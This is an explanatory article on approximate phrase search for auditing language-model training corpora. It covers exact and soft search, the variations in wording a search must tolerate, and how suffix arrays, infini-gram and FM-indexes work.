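# Approximate phrase search in language-model training corpora

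## Why exact search is not enough to audit training text

Approximate phrase search finds passages that resemble a given phrase without being identical to it. Researchers have recently built tools that do this for pretraining corpora, the large bodies of text on which developers first train a language model before tuning it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Much of what a model can recite or solve comes from that text, so people who want to explain a model's behavior search it.

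Auditors have to search training text because nobody can read it all. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) shows how text collections have grown, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Brown Corpus, a sample of American English from the 1960s, held 1 million tokens. Gigaword, a 2011 collection of news text, held 4 billion, and FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages, holds 1.4 trillion. A person reading 250 tokens a minute, day and night, would need more than 10,000 years to finish FineWeb-Edu. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, trained its Olmo 3 models on even more text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage alone, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

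Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *What's In My Big Data?* that developers who release a corpus usually describe how they made it but don't document its contents. The researchers examined ten corpora and found that about half the documents in one, RedPajama, were duplicates. They also found personal information, toxic language and questions from published tests.

Someone auditing a corpus may want to check for benchmark contamination, which occurs when training text contains test questions. A model trained on a test question may repeat an answer instead of working one out. Another common question is how often the corpus mentions a subject. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier work that found a high correlation between how often a term appears in training text and how well a model reasons with that term.

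Auditors also look for harmful or private text, which models can memorize and reproduce. Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoftMatcha* that when a model produces misinformation or somebody's private details, its developers need to find the training passages responsible.

Researchers also search training text to investigate where a given output came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that links the output of Ai2's models to matching text in their training data. In 2026, readers publicly accused the winner of a Commonwealth Foundation short story prize of submitting machine-written work. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) recounts how a research group at Stony Brook University ran the story through infini-gram, a search engine for exact phrases, and found distinctive fragments in public corpora, one of them close to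 a line on a fan-fiction website.

### Basic terms

Software splits text into tokens before indexing it or training a model on it. In an example from infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, "University of Washington" becomes three tokens, one for each word, and occurs 2,349,754 times in one corpus. A rarer word may become several tokens. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "University of Washington" is a 3-gram and "University of" is a 2-gram.

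A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A training procedure sets the numbers so that words people use in similar ways, such as "medal" and "medals", get similar lists. The English vectors in SoftMatcha 2 have 300 numbers each.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

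cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Yoneda and colleagues use 0.85 for "medal" and "medals" and 0.63 for "gold" and "bronze". The last figure is a warning that words with different meanings can score well above 0. Gold and bronze are different results, but their vectors are similar because people write about them in much the same sentences, and the vectors reflect only how words are used.

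Precision is the share of a search's results that are correct. In one test, Yoneda and colleagues inspected 36 questions that their tool had flagged and exact search had not, and judged 29 to be real cases of contamination, a precision of 81%. Recall is the share of all relevant passages that the search returned. If a corpus holds ten rewordings of a question and the search finds six, recall is 60%. Precision is much easier to measure than recall. An auditor can read 36 results, but would also need a list of every relevant passage the search missed to calculate recall over a trillion tokens.

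### What an exact count leaves out

An exact search returns only passages identical to the query, ignoring details such as capitalization. In FineWeb-Edu, Yoneda and colleagues found "olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. Removing one letter raised the count by a factor of 114. Someone who searched only for the first phrase to find out how much of the corpus is about Olympic champions would wrongly conclude that the subject is rare.

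Even the more common form of this awkward query, which a careful searcher would soon try, misses 22,506 occurrences of "olympic gold medallist". Because "medallist" is the British spelling, the missing text is not a random sample but comes mainly from Britain and countries that share its conventions. The four spellings, including 456 occurrences of "olympics gold medallist", appear 119,616 times in total. The original query found 0.7% of these occurrences, with perfect precision.

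Tracing has the same weakness. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers (the names programmers give to variables and functions). Renaming doesn't change how a program behaves, but every new name breaks the run of identical tokens. The tool still did well on 7-token snippets, because snippets that short seldom contain a renamed identifier. Beyond 15 tokens, the match broke into fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. The tool's mean reciprocal rank, a score that is highest when the right source ranks first in every search, was 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a rival method's.

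An exact-search count of zero rules out only that precise string. The Stony Brook group also studied self-published bestsellers, looking for expressions that occur in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's snapshot of the web. Tuhin Chakrabarty, who leads the group, told Ai2 that one can say "with some confidence" that such an expression came from books. But if a web page in the snapshot contained the same expression with one adjective changed, the count would still be zero, and the expression would look more exclusive to books than it is.

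### What a search has to do, and where the usual tools fail

Yoneda and colleagues set three requirements for a tool that searches training text. It has to scale to trillions of tokens, and their standard is an answer within one second for a query of about ten tokens. It has to tolerate variation, because people spell, inflect and phrase the same thing differently; Deguchi and colleagues mention "how r u" for "how are you". It also has to take word order into account. "Subtract 5 from 8" and "subtract 8 from 5" contain the same words but have different answers, so a tool that ignores order would treat two different test questions as the same.

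The table follows the ratings of Yoneda and colleagues, who built the tool in the last row. Soft search keeps the query's word order but also returns phrases with similar, added or missing words.

| Method | Fast enough at a trillion tokens | Accepts similar words | Accepts added or missing words | Keeps word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase index (infini-gram) | yes | no | no | yes |
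| Regular expressions (grep) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Keyword ranking (BM25) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Passage vectors | yes | by topic only | by topic only | no |
| Soft search (SoftMatcha 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The program grep reads a text from beginning to end and prints the lines that match a pattern. It builds no index, so every query requires another pass over the whole corpus. FineWeb-Edu takes up 6.7 terabytes, so a disk that reads 3 gigabytes a second would need about 37 minutes per query. Engines such as infini-gram avoid this pass by using a suffix array, a sorted list of every starting position in the text, but they find only exact phrases.

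Regular expressions, the pattern language that grep accepts, allow some variation. The pattern "olympics? gold medall?ist", in which a question mark makes the letter before it optional, covers all four spellings above. But the searcher must foresee each variant and write it in. That pattern does not match "Olympic champion" or "won gold at the Olympics", and a list of every synonym and every adverb that might appear in a fifty-word test question would be impractically long. Deguchi and colleagues add that rules of this kind work worst in languages with many irregular word forms. Programs that tolerate a few wrong letters, such as agrep, can match "medalist" with "medallist" but will probably not match "person" with its plural, "people".

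BM25 is a formula that many search engines use to rank documents. It scores each document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight than common ones. An inverted index, a table that lists where each word occurs, makes this fast even on very large collections. But BM25 ignores word order, and it ranks related documents rather than listing every place a phrase occurs, so it cannot count how often the phrase appears.

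This matters less than the table suggests for an auditor who only wants related documents. On a test of finding papers about COVID-19, 36.0% of the top 20 results from SoftMatcha 2 were relevant, against 33.8% for BM25. On a collection of scientific claims, the two tied at 42.7% for the first result. On a test of recognizing paraphrases, SoftMatcha 2 scored 84.3, BM25 82.8 and exact search with infini-gram 65.5, which puts BM25 much closer to soft search than to exact search. These figures come from SoftMatcha 2's developers. The arguments against BM25 concern word order and counting.

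Vector search, also known as dense retrieval, turns each passage into a single vector and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's. It doesn't need shared words, so it can match "won gold at the Olympics" with "Olympic champion". But a single vector for a whole passage mostly captures its topic. Deguchi and colleagues call the method coarse because it often returns text that is on the same subject as the query but otherwise unrelated to it. An article about a silver medalist may rank as high as one about a gold medalist, and there is no clear cutoff for counting a nearby passage as an occurrence.

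### Which corpora anyone can search

All of these tools need the text itself, and most prominent developers keep theirs private. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families, with a cutoff of August 29, 2026. They classed 14 releases as open source or reproducible because their developers had published substantial training data or enough information for outsiders to reproduce it. These came from OLMo, Apertus, Marin, K2, Pythia, BLOOM, Amber, MAP-Neo, GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT. The other 27 were open-weight releases from Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Falcon. People can download these models but have limited access to what went into them, and none met the audit's criterion for replicable data.

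The sample leans toward developers who write technical reports, so the true share of open corpora is probably lower. None of the 41 releases fully met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and test questions, although some developers had published partial figures. For most tests, outsiders who want to measure the overlap must therefore run the search themselves.

Ai2 offers the most complete material for such an audit. For Olmo 3, it released a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text and the mix of about 6 trillion tokens it used to train the models. An auditor should search the mix where possible, because it leaves out some of the pool and repeats other parts, so only the mix shows what the models processed.

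Two large releases came after the audit closed. On September 3, 2026, IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, published its K2 Horizon models together with their training data, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disclose neither their data nor their methods, according to the same report. In December, an EU-funded consortium announced a model trained on about 10 trillion tokens and put the training data under a free license (OpenEuroLLM, *Prelude 9B*). The consortium was still preparing the data from the last phase of training, according to Cornelißen's *Prelude 9B* (2026), so a search would miss that part for now.

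The label "open" doesn't reliably show whether a model's training text can be searched. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. Even that definition lets developers describe data they cannot share instead of releasing it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents a model, Soofi S, trained partly on such data. Most of its training text comes from public collections that anyone can search, including NVIDIA's Nemotron sets, Ai2's Dolma 3 and the multilingual HPLT, but some comes from Genios, a commercially licensed corpus that the developers are not allowed to share.

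For a closed model, the auditor has to search a substitute for the training data. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* gives access to indexes of public web text, including a 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A match shows that the text was on the web, where the developer could have collected it, but not whether the developer did collect it or kept it after filtering.

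## The differences in wording a search must tolerate

An auditor searching a corpus must decide which differences between the query and the text to ignore. A capital letter or a British spelling doesn't change the meaning. A new number in a math problem changes the answer but little else, and a translation changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. No single method handles all of these differences, and some that a reader would barely notice are hard for software to ignore.

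Many of the measurements below come from SoftMatcha 2, which uses word vectors to score each match's similarity to the search phrase. Identical phrases score 100%. Yoneda and colleagues discarded matches below 45% in their main English experiments and below 60% when they looked for test questions.

### Case, punctuation and character codes

Normalization removes the most superficial differences by rewriting the query and the corpus in one standard form before comparing them. infini-gram, an exact index, does not normalize capitals, so it treats "Gold" and "gold" as different. It also distinguishes a token that begins a word from the same letters inside one. When Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for 400 English phrases, most of them five words or shorter, infini-gram found nothing for 12.3%. Their own exact search, which ignores both distinctions, found nothing for 5.8%, and soft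 search found nothing for 2.3%. On these phrases, the simpler tokens eliminated more of the failures than the word vectors did. The test counted only searches that found nothing as failures, so a search that found one occurrence out of a thousand still passed.

Punctuation causes similar misses. One question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, begins "In order to go from national income to GDP one must". A page in FineWeb-Edu has the same words with a comma after "GDP", so an exact search misses it if the index stores commas as tokens. Deleting all punctuation would fix this case but would also turn "3.5" into "35", just as ignoring capitals turns "US" into "us".

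Some differences are invisible on the screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows the letter á to be stored either as a single character or as a plain "a" followed by a combining accent. Software that compares the stored numbers treats the two as different. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* advises programs to treat such pairs as equal, most easily by converting all text to one of two standard forms: NFC, which generally prefers the single character, or NFD, which splits it. Either form works if both the query and the corpus are converted to it. Text that is not already in NFC is rare, so this step seldom changes a result.

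The Unicode Consortium also defines two looser forms, NFKC and NFKD, which merge characters that differ in format. Both lose information. For example, NFKC turns "x²" into "x2", which could make an algebra question match unrelated text.

Developers often normalize text before training on it. *Steel-LLM* (2025), which describes a mainly Chinese model, lists steps that convert punctuation to its ASCII equivalents (the basic characters on an English keyboard) and unusual spaces to ordinary ones. *Bailong* (2024) describes a model for readers of traditional Chinese, whose developers instead replaced narrow punctuation with the full-width marks those readers prefer. A sentence pasted from the original web page can therefore fail to match its own copy in the training text unless the searcher converts the query the same way.

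### Spelling and inflection

Word vectors can match "medalist" with "medallist" without a list of variants. For the query "olympics gold medalist", SoftMatcha 2 gave a score of 89.1% to the version with "medallist", 86.4% to the version with "olympic", and 82.0% to the version with both changes. But "olympics silver medalist" scored 84.8%, so any cutoff low enough to admit both harmless changes together also admits a different medal. Counting differing letters would rank these phrases more sensibly, since the harmless changes together affect two letters and the change from "gold" to "silver" affects five.

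Counting letters works less well for inflection, the way words change form to show tense, number or grammatical role. A Latin transitive verb can have more than 100 finite forms, as Deguchi and colleagues point out, and forms of an irregular verb may share hardly any letters. In about 5 million words of Latin, the original SoftMatcha matched *est* ("is") with *sunt*, *erat*, *esset* and *fuit*, at word similarities between 0.56 and 0.65. It also matched *equus* ("horse") with *bos* ("cow") at 0.48 and *Minotaurus* at 0.49, only slightly below the inflected forms. These selected examples don't show how many forms the search missed.

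Inflection can lower a phrase's score sharply when several words change together. Yoneda and colleagues searched about a billion tokens of Russian web text for "золотую медаль на зимних олимпийских играх" ("a gold medal at the Winter Olympic Games"). A phrase about a bronze medal, which changes one word, scored 68.7%. The plural, "золотые медали" ("gold medals") at the same games, changes both the adjective and the noun, and scored only 45.2%. With the 60% cutoff, the search would return the bronze medal phrase but miss the plural gold medal phrase.

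### Missing and added words

A missing word breaks an exact match, but a search for shared n-grams may still succeed if the text on either side of the gap is long enough. For example, a web page might contain this 20-word question without its tenth word, "nonstop": "A train leaves at noon and travels 90 miles nonstop at 60 miles an hour. What time does it arrive?" The page would still match the 9 words before the gap and the 10 words after it.

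All eight 13-grams in the full question include the tenth word, so a check for any shared 13-gram finds nothing. A check for shared 8-grams still works. A run of r words contains r − 7 of them, so the first run has two and the second has three. The page therefore still contains five of the question's thirteen 8-grams.

Shorter n-grams only help up to a point. If the page lacked the seventh and fourteenth words instead, it would keep three runs of six words, and the 8-gram check would fail too. Reducing n further produces more accidental matches. Even an eight-word phrase such as "which of the following statements must be true" could come from exams on many subjects.

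SoftMatcha 2 allows for missing and added words directly, which the original SoftMatcha could not do. In FineWeb-Edu, the awkward phrase "importance of the machine learning" occurs 103 times. The version without "the" occurs 12,662 times, and SoftMatcha 2 gave it a score of 85.4%. The tool lowers the score only slightly for words such as "the" because they carry little information.

The same approach works for short grammatical words in other languages. Yoneda and colleagues searched 2.14 billion tokens of Japanese web text for 大阪までの2時間半 ("the two and a half hours to Osaka"). The best match was 大阪まで4時間半 ("four and a half hours to Osaka"), at 75.0%. It lacks the particle の, which links the destination to the length of time, and has a different number.

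In French, "de la vérification formelle" ("of formal verification") matched "la vérification formelle", without the preposition, at 79.9%. Removing the article as well lowered the score to 50.6%, although "vérification formelle" is still the same technical term. In Italian, "di roma e di napoli" ("of Rome and of Naples") scored 79.5% against versions that lacked either "di". The exact Italian phrase "generalmente di proprietà di" ("generally owned by") occurred only twice, but it occurred 284 times without its last word.

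A small word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. The French query "je mange de la viande" ("I eat meat") matched "ne mange de la viande", part of a negative sentence, at 69.7%, but matched "je consomme de la viande" ("I consume meat") at only 63.2%. Someone looking for statements by people who eat meat would have to read the matches and discard the negative ones.

### Changed numbers, names and synonyms

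Template leakage occurs when a training text matches a test question except for its numbers or names. One question in MATH, a set of competition problems, gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. FineWeb-Edu contains nearly the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. The corpus version also replaces "and" with "while" and drops a "the". The question is 20 words long, but the longest run it shares with the corpus version is only 6 words, "The sum of two numbers is". Both n-gram checks would miss this match, which Yoneda and colleagues found with soft search.

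People may disagree about when a shared template counts as leakage. One group of researchers classed "What is 123 / 8?" as leaked because a page explained the value of 163/4, but classed "Find the GCD of 25 and 55" as a false alarm even though a page worked out the greatest common divisor of 30 and 56.

For some purposes, a changed name makes a match useless. The best match for a German query about the bus from Graz to Vienna was text about the bus from Vienna to Munich. That match is useful to a linguist who studies how people describe journeys, but not to someone looking for the source of a claim about one route.

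Word vectors match synonyms for the same reason they match numbers and city names. Deguchi and colleagues searched 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia for "homemade bombs" and found 107 exact occurrences. Soft search returned 1,473 matches, including "home-made grenades" and "homemade missiles". The additional matches are useful to a developer who wants to remove dangerous instructions, but the total can't serve as a count of how often the corpus mentions bombs. Soft search can also match opposites, as when the query "John was born in" returned "Henry, died in".

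### The same words in another script

Chinese is written in simplified characters in mainland China and in traditional characters in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The phrases 我中午吃飯的 (traditional) and 我中午吃饭的 (simplified) differ in one character and both mean "what I eat at noon". When Yoneda and colleagues searched 2.24 billion tokens of Chinese web text for the traditional phrase, the simplified one scored 63.2%, while a traditional version without the final particle 的 scored 69.3%. When they searched for the simplified phrase, "what you eat at noon" scored 76.8%. Changing the script, which doesn't affect the meaning, lowered the score more than changing "I" to "you" did. This is probably because writers in different places use the two spellings, so the spellings occur in different texts and their learned vectors are less similar.

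Converting all text to one script before indexing avoids this estimate. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that WuDaoCorpora-Text, a Chinese training corpus, had all its traditional characters converted to simplified ones, and *Steel-LLM* lists the same conversion. If the query is converted too, the two phrases about eating at noon become identical, and an exact search finds both. Unicode normalization merges some duplicate Chinese characters, but it can't replace this conversion because it keeps 飯 and 饭 apart.

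Converting simplified Chinese to traditional characters introduces its own errors. The simplified character 发 can stand for 發 ("send out") or 髮 ("hair"), so the software must choose between them from context. OpenCC, the converter that *Bailong* describes, also replaced some idioms with terms common in Taiwan. Someone searching such a corpus for a sentence from a mainland website may first need to run the query through the same software.

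Romanized text is harder to convert. Many speakers of Indian languages type in Latin letters, such as "aap kaise hain" for the Hindi आप कैसे हैं ("how are you?"). *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu messages were romanized. Romanized words have no fixed spelling. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) lists "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" and "sumpoorn" for a Hindi and Urdu word meaning "complete". One set of word lists used in that paper, covering 11 South Asian languages, averages 2.8 romanized spellings per word. At that rate, a ten-word sentence could have nearly 30,000 spellings (2.8 to the tenth power).

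Romanizing the whole corpus by rule would be feasible. *One Script Instead of Hundreds* (2026) reports using a conversion program 27 times as fast as the original version on web text for pretraining. But a rule gives each word only one spelling, while people use many. ISO 15919, the standard the researchers applied to Hindi in one of their conversions, turns the word for "complete" into "saṁpūrṇa", which is not among the four spellings above. For Chinese, they used Pinyin, which follows pronunciation. It would make the two phrases about eating at noon identical but would also merge unrelated words that sound alike.

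Much romanized text never reaches a training corpus, because developers commonly discard web pages that language-identification software cannot label with confidence. Benton and colleagues report that, for India's official languages, the best earlier systems were almost 99% accurate on native scripts but just over 80% accurate on romanized text. They found that mC4, a large multilingual corpus, leaves out most romanized text in these languages. GlotCC, another such corpus, has only 32,400 sentences of romanized Hindi. If a search finds nothing in romanized Hindi, the filter may have removed the matching text.

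### Phrases that share few words

SoftMatcha 2 compares words one at a time, so it cannot treat "U.S." and "United States" as equivalent. At best, it can count the change as one replaced word and one missing word, and lower the score for both. Yoneda and colleagues suggest adding the vectors of neighboring words, but expect this to create so many more candidates that the search might become slow. A searcher can list well-known abbreviations and run a separate query for each form. This is practical for country names but not for every phrase with a one-word equivalent.

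A full paraphrase changes most of the words and may rearrange them. To test this, Yoneda and colleagues took 400 sentences of 20 to 50 words from a set of 10,000 FineWeb-Edu documents and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them with new vocabulary but the same details and logical flow. They then split each rewritten sentence into overlapping 4-word phrases, searched for those, and checked whether the original document ranked first. SoftMatcha 2 identified 85.8% of the documents when it gave rare words more weight, slightly more than with its standard scoring. The original SoftMatcha, which can't handle missing or added words, identified 74.5%.

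Even exact search identified about two-thirds of the documents, presumably because the rewriting kept names, figures and technical terms. The test was easier than a real audit, because a few unchanged phrases can identify one document among 10,000, whereas thousands of documents in a trillion-token corpus may share them. Passage vectors work better for finding heavily reworded text.

Translation removes almost all the shared words. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the Indian research lab AI4Bharat, presents a corpus of 2.83 trillion tokens made entirely of English documents translated into 22 Indian languages. Any test questions in those documents were translated too. The release also includes 225 billion tokens of romanized text, covering part of the translations in 12 of the languages. One English document can therefore appear in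 many languages and in two scripts of the same language, and an auditor who added up the matches would count it repeatedly.

In this corpus, the auditor can avoid the problem because every record includes the identifier of its English source. An exact search can also find some translated documents by their code, formulas and web addresses, which the developers instructed their translation model to leave unchanged. Ordinary numbers are less reliable because some of the text uses native digits in prose, so 22 may appear as २२. Where a corpus has no source identifiers, the main alternative is a multilingual passage model, which gives similar vectors to texts with the same meaning in different languages.

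### How tokenization limits what can vary

A soft search can replace, drop or add only whole tokens, so the choice of tokens determines which variations it can find. For English, SoftMatcha 2 normally uses whole words and has vectors for 400,000 of them. It handles words outside that vocabulary less well, and Yoneda and colleagues excluded queries containing such words when they tested the tool on real web searches. Japanese and Chinese do not put spaces between words, so a separate program must first decide where each word ends. The search could drop の from the Osaka query because that program had made it a separate token.

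Language models usually work with subwords, which are frequent pieces of words. This lets a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens cover any text, but a piece of a word often has no meaning for a vector to capture. Yoneda and colleagues repeated their search with the tokenizer and vectors of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on a sample of FineWeb-Edu with 11.2 billion such tokens. The tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "ch", "oc" and "olate". The search looked for tokens similar to each piece, and its results included "Ch oc ocoa", at 18.4%. Such a search can match "candy" or "cocoa" to "chocolate" only if the word breaks into similar pieces.

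Words that the tokenizer keeps whole fared better. A search for "gold medal" found "silver medal", but with a score of only 27.3%. Three versions that differed from the query only in capitalization ranked higher, but they scored between 42.5% and 53.7% because Llama 2 has separate tokens for "gold" and "Gold". Yoneda and colleagues had to lower the cutoff to 10% for this test. Even so, only 199 of the 392 queries that fit the tool's 12-token limit returned a full list of 20 phrases.

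More than 83% of the word occurrences in the sample were single tokens, so the researchers expect subword search to work reasonably well, especially if it ignores capitals. But common words make up most of that share. The words a tokenizer splits tend to be rarer, such as surnames and drug names, which auditors often look for. Search is also likely to work less well in languages with less text in the tokenizer's training data, because more of their words are split.

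The table compares how four families of methods handle each kind of variation. "If a run survives" means the method works when enough consecutive words remain unchanged.

| Variation | Exact phrase index | Shared n-grams and hashing | Soft search | Passage vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case and punctuation | after normalization | after normalization | yes | yes |
| Spelling | only with a list of variants | if a run survives | yes, for words with vectors | usually |
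| Inflection | no | if a run survives | often, but scores can fall sharply | usually |
| Missing or added words | no | if a run survives | yes, best for short grammatical words | usually |
| Changed numbers or names | no | if a run survives | often | yes, but may not tell versions apart |
| Synonyms | no | if a run survives | yes, along with some opposites | usually |
| Script | after conversion | after conversion | weakly | with a multilingual model |
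| Multi-word equivalents | only with a list of variants | if a run survives | no | usually |
| Full paraphrase | no | seldom | partly, through short phrases | usually |
| Translation | only unchanged parts, such as formulas | only unchanged parts | no | with a multilingual model |

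## How a trillion-word corpus is indexed for exact search

To find phrases similar to "olympics gold medalist", a soft search program generates candidates such as "olympic gold medallist" and uses exact search to check which occur in the corpus. One query can require hundreds or thousands of these checks, so each must take a tiny fraction of a second. The fastest tools sort the text in advance and save the result as an index.

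### Suffix arrays

A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, in alphabetical order of the suffixes themselves. To build one by hand for "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", number the words from 1 to 9, write out the suffix that starts at each word, and sort the suffixes:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
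|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 8 | cat ran |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 7 | 7 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 9 | 4 | the dog and the cat ran |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 8, 2, 5, 9, 3, 7, 1, 4. The index doesn't need the third column, because a program can read each suffix from the original text.

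Every phrase in the text is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so all occurrences of "the cat" are in consecutive rows. Binary search finds them by repeatedly checking the middle of the rows that remain. Row 5 starts with "ran", which comes before "the" alphabetically, so any match must be further down. The search then checks row 7, which starts with "the cat", and row 6, which starts with "saw", so row 7 is the first match. A similar search for the last match stops at row 8, because row 9 starts with "the dog". The phrase occurs twice, at positions 7 and 1.

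To count a phrase, the program needs only the first and last row numbers, so a phrase that occurs a million times takes about as long to count as one that occurs twice.

Even a failed search can be used to find the longest beginning of the phrase that occurs in the text. "The cat slept" would belong between rows 8 and 9. Row 8 shares its first two words and row 9 shares only the first, so the longest beginning that occurs is "the cat". OLMoTrace uses this shortcut to find long matches in training data.

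Each comparison halves the number of rows left, so a search through N suffixes takes about log₂ N comparisons, and doubling the corpus adds one more. A search takes about 20 comparisons in the Brown Corpus, which has 1 million tokens, and about 41 in FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.4 trillion.

An inverted index, which lists the positions of each word, doesn't scale as well. Yoneda and colleagues point out that its search time grows in proportion to how often the query's rarest word occurs. For a phrase made up of common words, such as "to be or not to be", the program has to work through very long lists that grow with the corpus. The original SoftMatcha used an inverted index, which would need about 20 terabytes of memory for a trillion tokens.

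Another option is to count every phrase in advance and store the counts in a table. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) estimates that a table of every 5-gram in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 TB. That table could not be used to look up a six-token phrase, whereas a suffix array can be searched for phrases of any length.

### infini-gram

*Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search engine that applies suffix arrays to corpora of this size. The engine stores each token as a two-byte number and each starting position in five bytes, or seven bytes per token. An index of RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore takes 9.8 TB. The developers also indexed Dolma, the Pile and C4, for 5 trillion tokens in all. By October 2025, the engine had answered more than 800 million queries from other people's programs, according to Liu, one of its developers.

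Sorting the suffixes requires jumping around the text so often that all of it has to be in memory. A trillion-token corpus is too large to fit, so the developers divide it into parts called shards and build a separate suffix array for each. The engine searches every shard and adds up the counts. RedPajama took about 48 hours to index on a machine with 128 processors and 1 TB of memory.

Counts can also be subtracted. If a developer removes documents from an indexed corpus, they can index only the removed documents and subtract those counts from the original counts instead of rebuilding the whole index.

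The index stays on disk during a search. Each comparison normally requires two disk reads, one to get a starting position from the suffix array and one to get the text at that position. A search takes about 40 comparisons, or about 80 reads, for each shard. These reads are scattered across the disk, and reading from disk is roughly a thousand times slower than reading from memory.

infini-gram reduces the delay by requesting entries that the search may need next before it needs them. This makes the average search about five times as fast. In RedPajama, the engine takes an average of 18 to 20 milliseconds (ms) to count a phrase of anywhere from 2 to 1,000 tokens. The phrase's length hardly matters because a computer usually reads about 4,000 bytes at a time, and comparing words it has already loaded is much faster than loading more.

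To show the passage around a match, the engine looks up the match's starting position in the text. A separate file lists where each document begins, so the engine doesn't have to scan outward for the edges of a document, which can be as long as 20 million tokens.

### infini-gram mini and the FM-index

In infini-gram's index, the starting positions take up two and a half times as much space as the tokens. infini-gram mini avoids storing most of these positions by using an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array. Biologists often use FM-indexes to search genetic sequences.

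The FM-index relies on a rearrangement of the text called the Burrows-Wheeler transform. Liu illustrates it with the word "banana". Add the symbol $ to mark the end, treat it as coming before every letter in the alphabet, and sort the suffixes as before. Then write down the letter that precedes each suffix in the word:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Preceding letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | $ | a |
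| 2 | 6 | a$ | n |
| 3 | 4 | ana$ | n |
| 4 | 2 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | 1 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | 5 | na$ | a |
| 7 | 3 | nana$ | a |

Nothing precedes the whole word, so row 5 gets the end marker. The last column, read downward, is the transform: annb$aa.

Each letter's occurrences appear in this column in the same order as the suffixes they begin. The first n in the column is the n of "banana" that begins row 6, the first suffix starting with n, and the second n begins row 7, the second such suffix. The orders match because the rows with a given letter in this column and the rows that start with that letter are both sorted by the text that follows the letter.

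The property makes it possible to search for "ana" from its last letter to its first:

1. The last letter is a. Rows 2 to 4 start with a.
2. The letter before it is n. In rows 2 to 4, the last column contains n, n and b. These are the first and second n in the column, so they lead to the first and second rows that start with n, which are rows 6 and 7. Both start with "na".
3. The first letter is a. Rows 6 and 7 both have an a in the last column. Row 1 contains an earlier one, so these are the second and third a, and they lead to the second and third rows that start with a. These are rows 3 and 4, which start with "ana".

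Two rows remain, so "ana" occurs twice. The search used only the last column and the number of rows that start with each letter, so the index can leave out the original text and keep only a sample of the starting positions.

Suppose the index keeps the positions for rows 1, 4 and 7. The stored position for row 4 is 2, so one match starts there. Row 3 has no stored position, but its preceding letter is the second n in the column, which leads to row 7. The suffix in row 7 starts one letter earlier, at stored position 3, so the other match starts at position 4. Keeping fewer positions saves space but means taking more steps backward to reach a stored one.

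infini-gram mini keeps every 32nd position. To display the text around a match, it rebuilds the passage letter by letter, also working backward. For this it needs a second list, which gives the row for every 64th position in the text. The compressed transform takes up about 0.26 times as much space as the corpus, and the two lists bring the total to 0.44 times.

The engine indexes bytes, the units in which computers store characters, rather than tokens. A query can therefore start or end in the middle of a word, and the developers don't have to choose a tokenizer.

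Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported indexing 83 TB of internet text in the November 2025 version of *Infini-gram mini*, up from 46 TB in an earlier version. The larger total includes the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. The researchers also used the index to survey benchmark contamination.

Building the index took 99 days on one 128-core machine, but 137 such machines could have finished in 19 hours. The work was feasible only because the researchers had rewritten the existing FM-index software to use many processors at once, which cut the indexing time for an 8.7-gigabyte file from 5,847 seconds to 324. Liu estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 TB of text, would take 1,200 days of machine time.

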